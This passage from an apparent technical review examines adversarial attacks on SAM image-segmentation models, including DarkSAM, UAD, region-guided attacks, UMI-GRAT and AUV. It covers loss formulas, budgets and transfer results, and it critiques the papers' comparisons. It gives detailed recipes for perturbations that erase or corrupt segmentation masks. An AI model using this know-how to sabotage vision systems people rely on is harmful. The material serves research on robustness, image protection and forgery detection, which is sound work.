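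The paper's text defines the foreground using the attacked image, while the pseudocode in the final version uses the clean image. The pseudocode makes more sense. If the attacked image defined the foreground, a pixel that had just left the mask would count as background, and the loss would push it back into the mask.

This loss is lowest for an inverted mask, yet the example masks in the paper are almost entirely black. One possible explanation is that a fixed pattern can't know where the objects are in a new picture, so it can't invert each mask separately. Suppose that all it could do was force the same logit $c$ on every pixel. If the foreground covers a share $p$ of the picture, the loss is

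$$p\,(c+\tau)^2 + (1-p)\,(c-\tau)^2$$

which is smallest at $c = \tau(1-2p)$. That value is negative, and the mask empty, when the merged foreground covers more than half the picture. If it covers less, the mask fills the whole picture. Merging several prompts enlarges the foreground and so would favour empty masks. Zhou and colleagues did find that the attack grew stronger between one prompt and ten, though it weakened again beyond ten, which this simple model doesn't predict. They suspect that too many random prompts add redundant information.

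### What the frequency term does to the picture

The other half of DarkSAM works on image frequencies. Low frequencies represent broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies represent fine texture. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier evidence that SAM relies more on texture than on shape, so they try to distort texture and leave shape intact.

They split the picture with a discrete wavelet transform into one low-frequency part, one high-frequency part and two in between. They then rebuild one picture from the low frequencies alone, $\phi(x)$, and another from the high frequencies alone, $\psi(x)$. (This $\phi$ is not the encoder.) The complete loss, which the attacker minimises, is

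$$J = J_{\text{spatial}} + \lambda\Big[\text{MSE}\big(\phi(x), \phi(x+\delta)\big) - \mu\, \text{MSE}\big(\psi(x), \psi(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.01$. The loss penalises changes to the low frequencies and rewards changes to the high ones, while the two middle parts don't appear in it.

A block of four pixels shows the effect. With the simplest wavelet, and colour values from 0 to 255, three changes of the same size contribute as follows:

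| Change to the four pixels (top row; bottom row) | Frequency | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| +8, +8; +8, +8 | Low | +6.4 |
| +8, +8; −8, −8 | Middle | 0 |
| +8, −8; −8, +8 | High | −0.064 |

The table also shows that the frequency term doesn't depend on the photograph. The wavelet transform is linear, so $\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)$ equals $\phi(\delta)$, except where pixels hit the limits of black or white. The term therefore only favours a fine-grained pattern over a blotchy one, and doesn't target texture in the photograph.

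That should make the perturbation harder to see, because people usually notice a broad change in brightness more easily than fine grain of the same strength. But the term doesn't lower the largest change, which is still 10/255. Zhou and colleagues introduce the constraint to make the attack stronger and more transferable, and don't measure how visible the result is.

Fine grain also has a practical weakness, since much of it averages away when SAM shrinks a large picture. Zhou and colleagues resized their pictures to 1024×1024 before adding their pattern, so the pattern itself was never shrunk. Someone protecting a large photo would need to allow for the shrinking, as Croce and Hein did by including the stretching in training.

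It is also unclear how much the frequency term contributes. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as in the pseudocode, its weighted penalty can't exceed about 0.00015, while single pixels in the spatial part have squared errors of 49 and 121. But Zhou and colleagues report that the term improves results on new datasets, and that removing any part of the loss weakens the attack. Perhaps their code uses a different scale.

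### How well DarkSAM works

Zhou and colleagues trained each pattern on 100 pictures and tested it on 2,000, using the small ViT-B encoder and a budget of 10/255. They used ADE20K, COCO, SA-1B and Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes. Including SA-1B departs from their own threat model, which denies the attacker SAM's training data. With one click per object, the mIoU with the reference masks was:

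| Training pictures | ADE20K | COCO | Cityscapes | SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.4% | 62.8% | 50.7% | 77.2% |
| ADE20K | 0.4% | 3.2% | 0.02% | 5.8% |
| COCO | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Cityscapes | 10.5% | 22.2% | 0.1% | 22.1% |
| SA-1B | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Box prompts were more resistant, as they are to other attacks. A pattern trained with box prompts on SA-1B left 5% on that dataset but 27% on COCO. The method also worked on HQ-SAM, PerSAM and MobileSAM, three variants of SAM, when Zhou and colleagues trained patterns on each.

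The attack is called "prompt-free", but its success depends a good deal on the type of prompt used in training. On COCO, a pattern trained with box prompts eliminated nearly all the overlap for click prompts, while one trained with clicks lowered the score for boxes only from 79% to about 54%. Training with five clicks and five boxes lowered the box score to about 7%, so the attacker needs to include both types, which is easy to do.

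A larger encoder helps more against DarkSAM than it did against image-specific attacks. On ADE20K, DarkSAM lowered the score for clicks by 65 points with ViT-B and by 44 with ViT-L. The attack is less sensitive to most of its settings. One hundred training images were enough, eight random seeds gave similar results, and thresholds from 1 to 1,000 made little difference. At a budget of 6/255, the score still fell by more than 45 points.

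The comparison with older methods probably makes DarkSAM's lead look much larger than it is. Zhou and colleagues adapted five of these methods, including Attack-SAM, and they lowered SAM's score by at most 13 points on any dataset, while DarkSAM lowered it by 51 to 77. But none of the five was designed to find universal perturbations for SAM. The comparison also omits the attacks by Croce and Hein and in *SAM Meets UAP*, although the paper cites both as concurrent work. Croce and Hein's perturbation lowered SAM's score on ADE20K by 49 points, with a smaller perturbation budget and the largest encoder. DarkSAM may well still be the strongest of the three attacks.

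### How universal is universal?

These "universal" perturbations were tested on a fairly narrow range of images. Croce and Hein trained and tested on the same dataset, and *SAM Meets UAP* reports scores only on SA-1B. The test images were not used in training, but they share the dataset's subjects, cameras and resolution, so a perturbation could do well partly because it suits that kind of image.

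DarkSAM's tests across datasets are much better evidence. A pattern trained on ADE20K removes almost all the masks on COCO, so the weakness isn't limited to one dataset. But a pattern trained on Cityscapes leaves a score of 22% on COCO, over a third of the clean score. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to Cityscapes containing only street scenes, and advise attackers to train on varied images. All four datasets consist of ordinary colour photographs, so these experiments don't show that the same pattern would work on X-rays or satellite images.

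The similarities in *SAM Meets UAP* suggest that one pattern can overwhelm the features of many different photographs when they pass through the same encoder. This is evidence of how SAM's encoder responds to the pattern more than of a flaw shared by all photographs.

A low mean IoU can also hide masks that survive the attack. With DarkSAM's mIoU of 0.1% on SA-1B, no more than about one mask in 300 could have kept an IoU of at least 0.5, but with Croce and Hein's 11.2%, more than a fifth could have. This difference matters to an attacker who needs the segmentation to fail on every image.

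### Universal attacks on SAM 2 and SAM 3

The old patterns have worked less well on newer models. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) reports that DarkSAM cut SAM's score by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%, and it presents a new universal attack, UAP-SAM2. In 2026, two teams found universal patterns for SAM 3 that also work when the prompt is a phrase, one in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* and the other led by Wang. Like Croce and Hein, Wang and colleagues found that the effect depends steeply on the budget, with little effect at 4/255 and a loss of two thirds at 8/255.

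The strongest results on video come from Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*. Their attack, AUV, is motivated by a weakness of mask removal. A video model stores the first frame in memory using the raw mask scores from before the threshold, so even an empty mask can leave a faint trace of the object, and the model may find the object again later.

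AUV attacks the memory directly. For the first frame, its loss pulls the stored features towards those that an all-zero mask would produce and away from those of the correct mask. For later frames, the loss minimises how much the features vary across the frame after the model has read from its memory, so that no region stands out as the object.

Shen, Liu and Ding retrained the older attacks on SAM 3 with the same training videos and a budget of 10/255. On DAVIS, the J&F scores, here in percent, were:

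| Attack | Full mask as prompt | Click | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 72.1 | 89.1 |
| Attack-SAM | 68.3 | 30.2 | 63.2 |
| DarkSAM | 58.5 | 25.0 | 52.5 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 55.4 | 23.9 | 47.4 |
| AUV | 8.4 | 7.1 | 7.6 |

DarkSAM does considerable damage here, although it had no effect when Wang and colleagues adapted it to SAM 3 and prompted the model with phrases on single images. AUV's advantage is largest when the user supplies a full mask, the most informative prompt. With that prompt, AUV at least halved the score in 89% of the frames SAM 3 tracked successfully before the attack, compared with 36% for UAP-SAM2.

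AUV was trained on videos from a different dataset, YouTube-VOS, so familiar footage alone doesn't explain the DAVIS result. But the attack doesn't work equally well on every dataset. On MOSEv2, which has more complex scenes, it lowered SAM 3's score for full-mask prompts from 60.3 to 24.6, about two fifths of its normal level.

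## Does an attack made on one segmentation model work on another?

Universal perturbations work on pictures the attacker has never seen, but researchers usually test them on the same model they used to compute them. Someone who perturbs a photograph to protect it can't choose which model a stranger will use on it, and that model may be a faster imitation of SAM or have a different design. Early attacks transferred poorly. PATA, for example, lost most of its effect when transferred from SAM's smallest encoder to its largest.

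### Pushing features away or pulling them towards a target

An untargeted feature attack, such as Croce and Hein's, moves an image's features as far as possible from their original values, while a targeted one, such as PATA, moves them towards the features of another picture. Lu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, found that this choice affects how well the perturbation works on a second model.

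Two older attacks, the untargeted TAP and the targeted AA, were compared on 100 images from SA-1B. The measure was the cosine similarity between each image's clean and attacked features, where 1 means that the features point in the same direction. Both attacks lowered the similarity on the source model, the one they were made on. On a second model of similar design, AA changed the features about as much as on the source model, while TAP hardly changed them.

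An attack aimed at another photograph's features can transfer better than an untargeted one. Suppose the attacker can add one of two faint patterns to a picture. One contains traces of another photograph's outlines, which any model trained on photographs responds to, and it shifts the features by 3 on both the source model and a second model. The other is a texture that happens to suit the source model's particular weights, and it shifts the features by 10 on the source model but by only 0.5 on the second model. An untargeted attack uses the texture because it maximizes the shift on the source model. An attack aimed at the other photograph's features has to use the outlines, which work on both models.

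Lu and colleagues think the problem is worse for SAM than for a classifier. Pushing a classifier's features away from "dog" tends to push them towards another class, which a second classifier has probably learned too. SAM doesn't sort objects into classes, so pushing its features away from the original may act like random noise on another model, and SAM and its relatives tolerate noise fairly well.

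The effect on the masks was smaller than might be expected from the feature measurements. On SAM-H, the version of SAM with the largest encoder, mIoU was still 72.9% after AA and 77.4% after TAP. So a natural target helps, but it doesn't produce a strong attack by itself.

### How UAD makes its own target

Lu and colleagues' attack, Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation (UAD), makes its target by warping the original picture instead of using a random photograph. A random photograph may be too similar to the original in structure, or it may have features that a small perturbation can't reproduce. The warped picture still has natural textures and recognisable parts of objects, but in the wrong places.

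The warp is a flow field $w$, which gives every pixel $p$ a horizontal and a vertical shift, $w(p) = (\Delta u, \Delta v)$. Shifts can be fractions of a pixel, in which case the method blends neighbouring pixels. This makes the warped picture $\hat{I}$ a smooth function of the shifts, so gradient descent can adjust them. The first stage of UAD looks for the warp that minimises three terms:

$$\hat{I}^* = \arg\min_{\hat{I}} \; L_D + \lambda_C L_C + \lambda_F L_F$$

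The structural term, $L_D = \text{SSIM}(\hat{I}, I)$, pushes the warped picture to differ from the original. SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two pictures are in local brightness, contrast and structure, and identical pictures score 1. The score soon fell to zero and the warp stopped developing. Lu and colleagues therefore optimise several flow fields at once and combine patches from the resulting pictures into a collage.

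The control term keeps the warp from scrambling the picture:

$$L_C = \lambda_1 \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \|w(p) - w(q)\|_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_p \|w(p) - \bar{w}\|_2$$

Here $N(p)$ is the set of pixels next to $p$, and $\bar{w}$ is the average shift. The first sum, called total variation, penalises neighbours that move differently. The second is a variance term, which penalises any departure from the average. For a row of five pixels that move only sideways, with each neighbouring pair counted once, the terms come to:

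| Shifts of the five pixels | Total variation | Variance term |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 0, 20, 0, 20, 0 | 80 | 48 |

The penalty is zero for sliding the whole row, small for stretching it, and largest for shuffling its pixels. A patch that slides as a unit keeps its texture and looks natural.

The fidelity term keeps the target within reach. With $f$ for the image encoder and $r'$ for a trial perturbation within the budget, it is

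$$L_F(\hat{I}, I + r') = 1 - \cos\big(f(\hat{I}), f(I + r')\big)$$

Each time the warp changes, UAD runs a short attack towards the new target to measure how close a permitted perturbation can get. The attack takes four steps of 2/255, just enough to reach the edge of the usual 8/255 budget. Using 40 steps instead of four improved the final match only slightly and took ten times as much computation.

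The second stage fixes the target and computes the actual perturbation $r$:

$$r^* = \arg\min_r \; L_F(\hat{I}, I + r) - L_F(I, I + r)$$

The two ones in the formula cancel, which leaves the attacked picture's similarity to the original minus its similarity to the target. UAD therefore also rewards moving away from the original, which makes it partly untargeted. The paper's pseudocode includes only the target term, so anyone reimplementing UAD has to choose between the two versions. With 40 steps in each stage, the whole procedure takes roughly 240 gradient computations per picture, six times as many as an ordinary 40-step attack.

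### What UAD does to models it wasn't computed on

Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on SAM-B, the version of SAM with the smallest encoder, at 8/255. They used the 1,000 SA-1B images, with 98,875 masks, on which Liu and colleagues later tested their region-guided attack, and tried several clicks and boxes for each mask. They then gave the attacked pictures to SAM-L, SAM-H and FastSAM, a faster model that uses a convolutional network instead of SAM's transformer. The mIoU with the correct masks was:

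| Attack | SAM-B (source) | SAM-L | SAM-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM, many clicks | 68.1% | 77.1% | 78.7% | 38.1% |
| TAP | 63.5% | 75.1% | 77.4% | 37.7% |
| AA | 61.1% | 70.7% | 72.9% | 32.6% |
| PATA++ | 61.5% | 71.0% | 73.2% | 32.9% |
| UAD | 51.5% | 66.1% | 69.0% | 28.8% |
| Region-guided attack | 26.6% | 28.6% | 31.0% | 5.3% |

UAD beats all the earlier attacks on every model. But neither paper gives the scores for clean pictures, so the table doesn't show how much damage each attack did. An attack presumably doesn't improve the masks, so the clean score should be at least as high as the score after the weakest attack. If so, UAD lowered the score by at least 11 points on SAM-L and at least 9.7 on SAM-H.

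The attack does transfer, but it would offer weak protection. On SAM-H, only 23% of the masks fell below an IoU of 50%, and only 10% fell below 10%. A stranger using that model would still get a roughly correct mask about three times out of four.

The region-guided attack looks far stronger than the seven older attacks, but the comparison may not be quite fair. Liu and colleagues' results for the older attacks match Lu and colleagues' down to the standard deviations, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the attacks again. If the two teams chose their prompts differently, that could explain part of the gap.

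### Is FastSAM fooled, or just less accurate?

Every attack leaves FastSAM below 39%, even those that barely affect SAM-L. Lu and colleagues suggest that FastSAM is less robust because its developers trained it on only 2% of SA-1B. A simpler explanation is that it makes worse masks to begin with. Two later comparisons, *On Efficient Variants of Segment Anything Model* (2024) and *Looking Locally* (2025), measured its mIoU on clean pictures:

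| Test | FastSAM | SAM-H |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, one random click | 47.3% | 55.6% |
| COCO, box | 60.5% | 77.4% |
| LVIS, one random click | 29.8% | 59.8% |
| LVIS, box | 50.4% | 78.0% |
| Average over several datasets, box | 48.9% | 75.4% |

The last row comes from *Looking Locally* and the others from *On Efficient Variants of Segment Anything Model*. LVIS covers more than 1,200 object categories, many of them rare.

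None of these tests used SA-1B, but they allow a rough estimate of FastSAM's clean score on it. Lu and colleagues tried five clicks and three box sizes per mask. Weighting the click and box scores five to three gives FastSAM a clean average of about 52% on COCO and 38% on LVIS. The LVIS figure is very close to FastSAM's score after Attack-SAM, so that attack may have had no effect on it. If the clean score on SA-1B lies between these two averages, FastSAM's 28.8% after UAD is a loss of about 9 to 23 points.

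The spread of the scores also fits this explanation. After Attack-SAM, 48% of FastSAM's masks had an IoU below 10% and 40% had one above 50%, with few in between. A model that often misses objects altogether would produce this pattern without any attack. But poor accuracy alone cannot explain a figure as low as the region-guided attack's 5.3%.

### Larger source models and ensembles

SAM-B is the cheapest source model, and earlier research on adversarial attacks suggested that perturbations from larger models transfer better. Lu and colleagues tested this with UAD:

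| Source | SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-B | 51.5% | 66.1% | 69.0% | 28.8% |
| SAM-L | 61.7% | 55.4% | 69.0% | 31.3% |
| SAM-H | 61.1% | 63.9% | 63.3% | 30.6% |
| SAM-B and SAM-L together | 50.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% | 27.4% |

A larger source hardly helps. SAM-L is no better than SAM-B for attacking SAM-H, and both larger models are slightly worse for attacking FastSAM.

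Attacking SAM-B and SAM-L together, as an ensemble, is meant to favour perturbations that don't depend on one model. Lu and colleagues write that the ensemble beats SAM-B alone by a considerable margin, but the large gain is on SAM-L, which was part of the ensemble. On the two models outside the ensemble, the gains were 0.6 and 1.5 points. SAM-B and SAM-L share their training data and much of their design, so an ensemble of more varied models might do better.

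### Random transformations may matter more than the target

Liu and colleagues' experiments make the natural target look less important. With perturbations computed on SAM-B, different versions of their region-guided attack left the following mIoU on SAM-H:

| Version | mIoU on SAM-H |
|---|---|
| Plain attack, no guide map | 75.2% |
| Guide map | 74.5% |
| Guide map and momentum | 73.9% |
| The same with random shifts, rotations and rescaling | 38.1% |
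| The same with gradients averaged over several image sizes | 31.2% |
| Complete method, with a photograph instead of the map | 36.9% |
| Complete method, with random noise instead of the map | 42.3% |
| Complete method, with a black image instead of the map | 44.6% |
| Complete method, with no map at all | 33.2% |

Photographs make better targets than noise or a black image, as Lu and colleagues would predict. But with random transformations, even the black image gives far better transfer than UAD's 69.0%. The last row is the hardest to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' theory, because the attack without a map did better than the attack aimed at photographs. Without a map, the loss presumably keeps only the term that pushes features away from the original, which makes the attack untargeted.

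A plausible reason is that a perturbation that works only when it lines up exactly with the source model's processing stops working when it is moved and rotated. The attack then has to rely on changes that affect the features more generally, which are more likely to affect other models too.

Lu and colleagues found the opposite. When they added random resizing to UAD, the mIoU on SAM-H rose from 69.0% to 71.3%, so the attack got weaker. Adding momentum didn't help either. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an older attack with momentum left SAM-H's mIoU at 75.4%, while one that also resized and padded the picture at random left it at 47.8%. The two teams used different losses and may have altered the pictures to different degrees, but these differences don't clearly explain why the same kind of change helped Liu's attack so much and hurt Lu's.

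### The region attack on other versions of SAM

Shen and colleagues also got good transfer by altering the picture during the attack. Of their two region attacks, T-RA adds noise and frequency changes to the picture and S-RA doesn't. They computed the perturbations on ViT-B, the encoder in SAM-B, and tested them on ViT-H, the one in SAM-H. Here the mIoU is with the clean masks:

| Budget | Attack-SAM, one click | S-RA | T-RA |
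|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 59.6% | 46.3% | 45.0% |
| 4/255 | 48.5% | 43.3% | 17.7% |
| 8/255 | 44.0% | 40.8% | 9.3% |
| 16/255 | 32.5% | 31.6% | 11.4% |

T-RA attacks the masks directly and doesn't imitate another picture, so a natural target isn't necessary for transfer. It's less clear that the frequency changes explain the transfer. When Shen and colleagues reduced them to at most 1%, the mIoU at 4/255 was still 19.3%, less than half the mIoU under S-RA. Most of the transfer may therefore come from the random noise or from averaging over several altered copies.

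They then tried T-RA on models derived from SAM or designed to replace it:

| Model | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQ-SAM, smallest | 51.6% | 21.5% | 2.6% | 0.01% |
| HQ-SAM, largest | 71.0% | 42.1% | 29.5% | 37.1% |
| MobileSAM | 72.9% | 52.7% | 57.0% | 58.4% |
| FastSAM, small | 40.1% | 35.1% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| FastSAM, large | 67.5% | 60.2% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| EfficientSAM, small | 11.8% | 11.5% | 11.6% | 11.4% |
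| EfficientSAM, tiny | 8.1% | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.1% |

HQ-SAM adds a component to SAM that produces sharper masks, without changing SAM's weights. Its smallest version therefore uses the same encoder on which Shen and colleagues computed the attack. That version's near-total failure is stronger evidence that the attack still works after a decoder component is added than that it transfers to a new model.

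MobileSAM is a better test because its small encoder was trained to reproduce the output of ViT-H but has a different structure. It kept more than half of its overlap at every perturbation budget, so two encoders can produce similar features for ordinary images and still react differently to a perturbation. Raising the budget above 4/255 didn't help the attack on MobileSAM, perhaps because the added perturbation had effects specific to ViT-B.

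EfficientSAM has the lowest scores at small budgets, but they are hard to believe. Raising the budget eightfold, from 2/255 to 16/255, changed them by less than one point, and a working attack should be much weaker at the smaller budget. The model also does better than that on clean pictures. *On Efficient Variants of Segment Anything Model* reports an mIoU of 45% to 53% on COCO with one click. A mismatch in the reference masks, or an error in how the test ran the model, would explain the flat scores better than an unusually successful attack. A test on clean pictures would have shown whether the scores were low even without the attack.

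### A few pictures on Meta's website

In 2024, Shen and colleagues also uploaded a few attacked pictures to Meta's online SAM demo. The web interface made a large test impractical, so they picked the images by hand and inspected the masks. Some attacks worked, but some clicks inside the attacked rectangle still produced good masks. Shen and colleagues suspect that the website processed the pictures first or had some defence. It may also have used a larger encoder than the ViT-B on which they had computed the perturbations.

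Liu and colleagues ran a similar test at 4/255 with clicks, boxes and the automatic mode. In their example pictures, the region-guided attack disrupted the masks, while most of the older attacks had little effect. The two tests show that an attack on a public service can succeed without access to its model, but they don't show how often, because the pictures were hand-picked.

### Why the attacks fail on SEEM

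These target models are all versions of SAM or models that other teams built to do the same job. SEEM, a promptable model from 2023 that also labels objects, is less closely related to SAM. Croce and Hein added their universal perturbation, computed on SAM at 8/255, to SEEM's input images. In their examples, most of SEEM's labels stayed the same, especially with its larger encoder, and the other damage was mild.

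Attacking SEEM's own encoder worked even at 1/255, so SEEM isn't especially robust. But it doesn't share SAM's weaknesses. Croce and Hein attribute this to the different features of the two encoders.

Their perturbation was untargeted, so Lu and colleagues' theory would predict that it transfers badly. But *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* reports in its supplement that UAD, which has a natural-looking target, didn't transfer to SEEM either. It attributes this to SEEM's training on pictures with labelled objects, which gives its features information about categories that SAM's lack. This result limits the theory, because if every vision model responded to a move towards a natural picture, UAD should have had some effect on SEEM too.

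SEEM differs from SAM in architecture, training data and task, so these experiments can't show which difference protects it. Training one architecture on each dataset separately would help distinguish the effect of the training data from the effects of the other differences.

### Physical attacks

An attacker who can't edit the image file has to put something in front of the camera, and probably doesn't know the model either. A printed patch can have any colours, but it covers only part of the view and has to work from different distances and in different light.

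There seems to be no published attack of this kind on SAM. The nearest work concerns conventional segmentation networks. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes a billboard whose printed pattern Nesti and colleagues optimised for one street scene, and adds that physical attacks on segmentation had received little attention. Shen and colleagues mention that Qiao and colleagues tested SAM with visible patches and occlusions, but these were digital changes to image files, and a patch that works in a file may fail when printed and photographed from across a road.

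### Can these attacks protect pictures?

Lu and colleagues developed UAD to protect images from one-click segmentation, which they worry makes it easy to steal artwork, or to cut people out of photographs and put them into misleading advertisements and news. They imagine users applying UAD to their pictures before uploading them, and call the goal "the right to be unsegmented". Their examples include paintings, sculptures and personal photos, but these use a perturbation budget of 12/255, which is larger than in their main test. Croce and Hein also suggest that universal perturbations could protect privacy if they worked on unknown models.

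The person copying the picture has an advantage over its owner, who has to choose a perturbation once, before posting. The copier can try several models, needs only one of them to work, and can wait for a better one. Even if the owner later replaces the picture with a better-protected version, copies of the old one remain in circulation.

The models in these transfer tests all date from 2023. SAM 2 and SAM 3 have different image encoders from the first SAM, so the results on SEEM and MobileSAM are probably a better indication of how well protection would work against them than the results on HQ-SAM. Protection is most likely to last against tools that keep the original encoder, and perhaps through minor updates such as SAM 3.1. It will probably weaken when a new encoder is introduced. Croce and Hein propose computing one perturbation on several models, which might delay this, but UAD's use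 of a small ensemble improved the attack only slightly on models outside the ensemble.

Lu and colleagues also considered asking model publishers to refuse to segment protected pictures. They concluded that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, and it would not affect models people have already downloaded.

Song, Luo and Wan (2026), in *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery*, describe a use that doesn't require transfer. They alter a picture so that SAM gives nearly the same score to every pixel, as if the picture were blank. If someone later edits part of it, the edit disturbs the perturbation there, and the changed area stands out when an investigator runs SAM. It doesn't matter whether the forger's own tools can segment the picture, because the investigator chooses the model used to detect the forgery and can keep using the first SAM after newer versions appear.

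In an ablation test, SAM's mask overlapped the real edit with an IoU of 0.955 when the full method was used, compared with 0.378 for pictures without the perturbation. Randomly degrading the pictures lowered the IoU only to 0.931. On six older collections of forged photographs, the IoUs varied much more, from 0.27 to 0.74. The method allows perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit, and photographers may find them too visible in smooth areas such as skies.

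## Does an attack carry over to other tasks and fine-tuned models?

Nearly all the target models so far, like SAM, outline whatever a user points at. But the attacker may have only an image classifier, the target may be a medical model that a hospital built from SAM, or the images may be video frames. Whether an attack still works in these cases depends mostly on how much of the source model the target still contains.

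### From ordinary vision networks to SAM

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested transfer from the least related source model, a vision transformer that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They computed a perturbation on this classifier and gave the altered picture to SAM with many clicks. Several masks disappeared, but many remained. They call this a partial success and think it is to be expected because classification and segmentation are different tasks. Their only evidence is an example picture, with no score or comparison with random noise, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the attack's design.

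A semantic segmentation network is a closer relative of SAM because it also makes a decision about every pixel. Jia, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *TranSegPGD*, attacked one such network, PSPNet. Their attack starts by concentrating on the pixels that are hardest to misclassify. In a second stage, it gives more weight to pixels whose class probabilities have moved furthest from their clean values, on the theory that these are the most likely to stay wrong on another network. With $q_j$ for the clean probability of class $j$ and $p_j$ for the probability under attack, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

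$$D = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Suppose the network originally gave a pixel a 90% chance of being cat and a 10% chance of being dog. If the attack changes these to 40% and 60%, the distance is 0.75. If it changes them to 10% and 90%, the distance is 1.76. The network labels the pixel "dog" in both cases, but the second change gets more weight.

SAM's mIoU on photographs from VOC fell under these perturbations, and it fell further with the two-stage weighting than without it. The paper shows the SAM scores only as bars in a chart, and its main text doesn't explain how the team prompted SAM. Its exact scores for conventional networks are more informative. At 8/255, perturbations computed on PSPNet with a ResNet-50 encoder had these effects:

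| Target network | Clean mIoU | After PGD | After TranSegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 (source) | 78.6% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 78.2% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 79.1% | 36.9% | 34.6% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 80.6% | 38.6% | 36.7% |

The target keeps almost half its score if its encoder is replaced, but is hardly protected if only the part that turns features into labels is replaced. The special weighting adds only about two points on networks with a different encoder. Progress since then has been gradual. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an average gain of 8.55% in transfer success between conventional networks.

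Attacks made on PSPNet probably transfer less well to SAM than to another ResNet, because SAM's encoder is a transformer. Segmenter, a conventional segmentation network that is also a transformer, scored 79% on clean pictures and still scored 54% after an attack with a momentum version of TranSegPGD.

The near-total transfer from PSPNet to DeepLabV3 is probably due largely to shared pre-trained weights. Developers usually build networks like these by further training the same pre-trained ResNet-50 weights. A company that builds its own model from SAM does much the same with SAM's weights.

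### How fine-tuning changes the gradient

When developers adapt SAM to a special task, they typically adjust the image encoder and retrain the small decoder from scratch. An attacker can download SAM but doesn't have the private adapted model or its training images. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) designed the UMI-GRAT attack for this situation in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*. Like Croce and Hein's attack, it distorts the encoder's output, because the private model's encoder is adapted from SAM's.

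The inherited encoder is no longer quite the same, however. Treat SAM's encoder as a chain of $m$ modules $f^1, \dots, f^m$, and let $h^i$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to module $i$. By the chain rule, the gradient the attacker needs and the one SAM provides are

$$g_{\text{private}} = \nabla L \prod_{i=1}^{m} (\nabla f^i + \nabla h^i), \qquad g_{\text{SAM}} = \nabla L \prod_{i=1}^{m} \nabla f^i$$

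Because the modules' gradients multiply, small changes compound. Suppose a colour value affects the loss along two paths through the 12 blocks of ViT-B. One path contributes +1.0 to the gradient and the other −1.2, so the total is −0.2 and an attacker who wants to raise the loss lowers the colour value. If fine-tuning strengthens the first path by 1% in every block and weakens the second by 1%, the contributions become +1.13 and −1.06. The total is now positive, so lowering the colour value reduces the fine-tuned model's loss.

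The formula proves that the two gradients differ after any change to the weights, however slight, but it doesn't show by how much. To find out, Xia and colleagues measured how far an ordinary attack moves the features in SAM and in the private model. The attack moved the private model's features much less than SAM's on medical scans and pictures of shadows, but almost as far on pictures of camouflaged animals. Outlining an animal in a photograph is close to what SAM was originally trained to do, so fine-tuning for that task presumably leaves more of the relevant processing intact.

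### Noise in place of the unknown changes

The attacker doesn't know $h^i$, but can look for a perturbation that works under many small random changes to the modules. Xia and colleagues add noise in proportion to each module's gradient and ignore terms in which several noise values multiply each other. This leads to a loss that the attacker maximises:

$$L_{\text{GR}} = \Big\| d^m + \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \varepsilon_i\, d^i \Big\|$$

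Here $d^i$ is the difference between the attacked and clean outputs of module $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise centred on zero. The first term, $d^m$, is the usual feature attack. The sum randomly adds or subtracts differences from earlier modules. Fresh noise at each step keeps the perturbation from depending on one exact route through the encoder.

Liu and colleagues' region-guided attack got most of its transfer from random shifts and rotations of the picture. This is similar to UMI-GRAT's approach, except that it varies the input instead of the model. UMI-GRAT's noise also adds little computing time. An attack on one picture took 0.36 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 0.32 for an ordinary attack with momentum and about three seconds for a method that shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture.

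Real fine-tuning pushes the weights in whatever direction suits the new task rather than at random, so the derivation motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

### A prepared starting point

UMI-GRAT also starts from a prepared pattern instead of a blank perturbation. The pattern should already harm most pictures, and a few further steps should be enough to fit it to a new one. To train it, the method makes two copies of the current pattern $\delta$. The first, $\delta_1$, takes five ordinary attack steps on a training picture. The second, $\delta_2$, makes the smallest extra change that pushes the features past a set distance. A meta-learning algorithm called Reptile combines them:

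$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\delta_1 - \delta) + (\delta_2 - \delta)\big]$$

The team set $\eta$ to 1, so the new pattern is the average of the two copies. For example, if a colour change starts at 2 and the copies move it to 8 and 4, the new value is 6.

Xia and colleagues trained the pattern on ViT-H for seven rounds, using 10,000 pictures from ImageNet and 10,000 from SA-1B. The attacker does this once. For each new picture, a single step then adjusts the pattern so that the picture's average features move closer to those of natural photographs, and ten steps with the noisy loss follow. (The published pseudocode adds the gradient in the adjusting step, which would move the features further away.)

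### Scans, shadows and camouflaged animals

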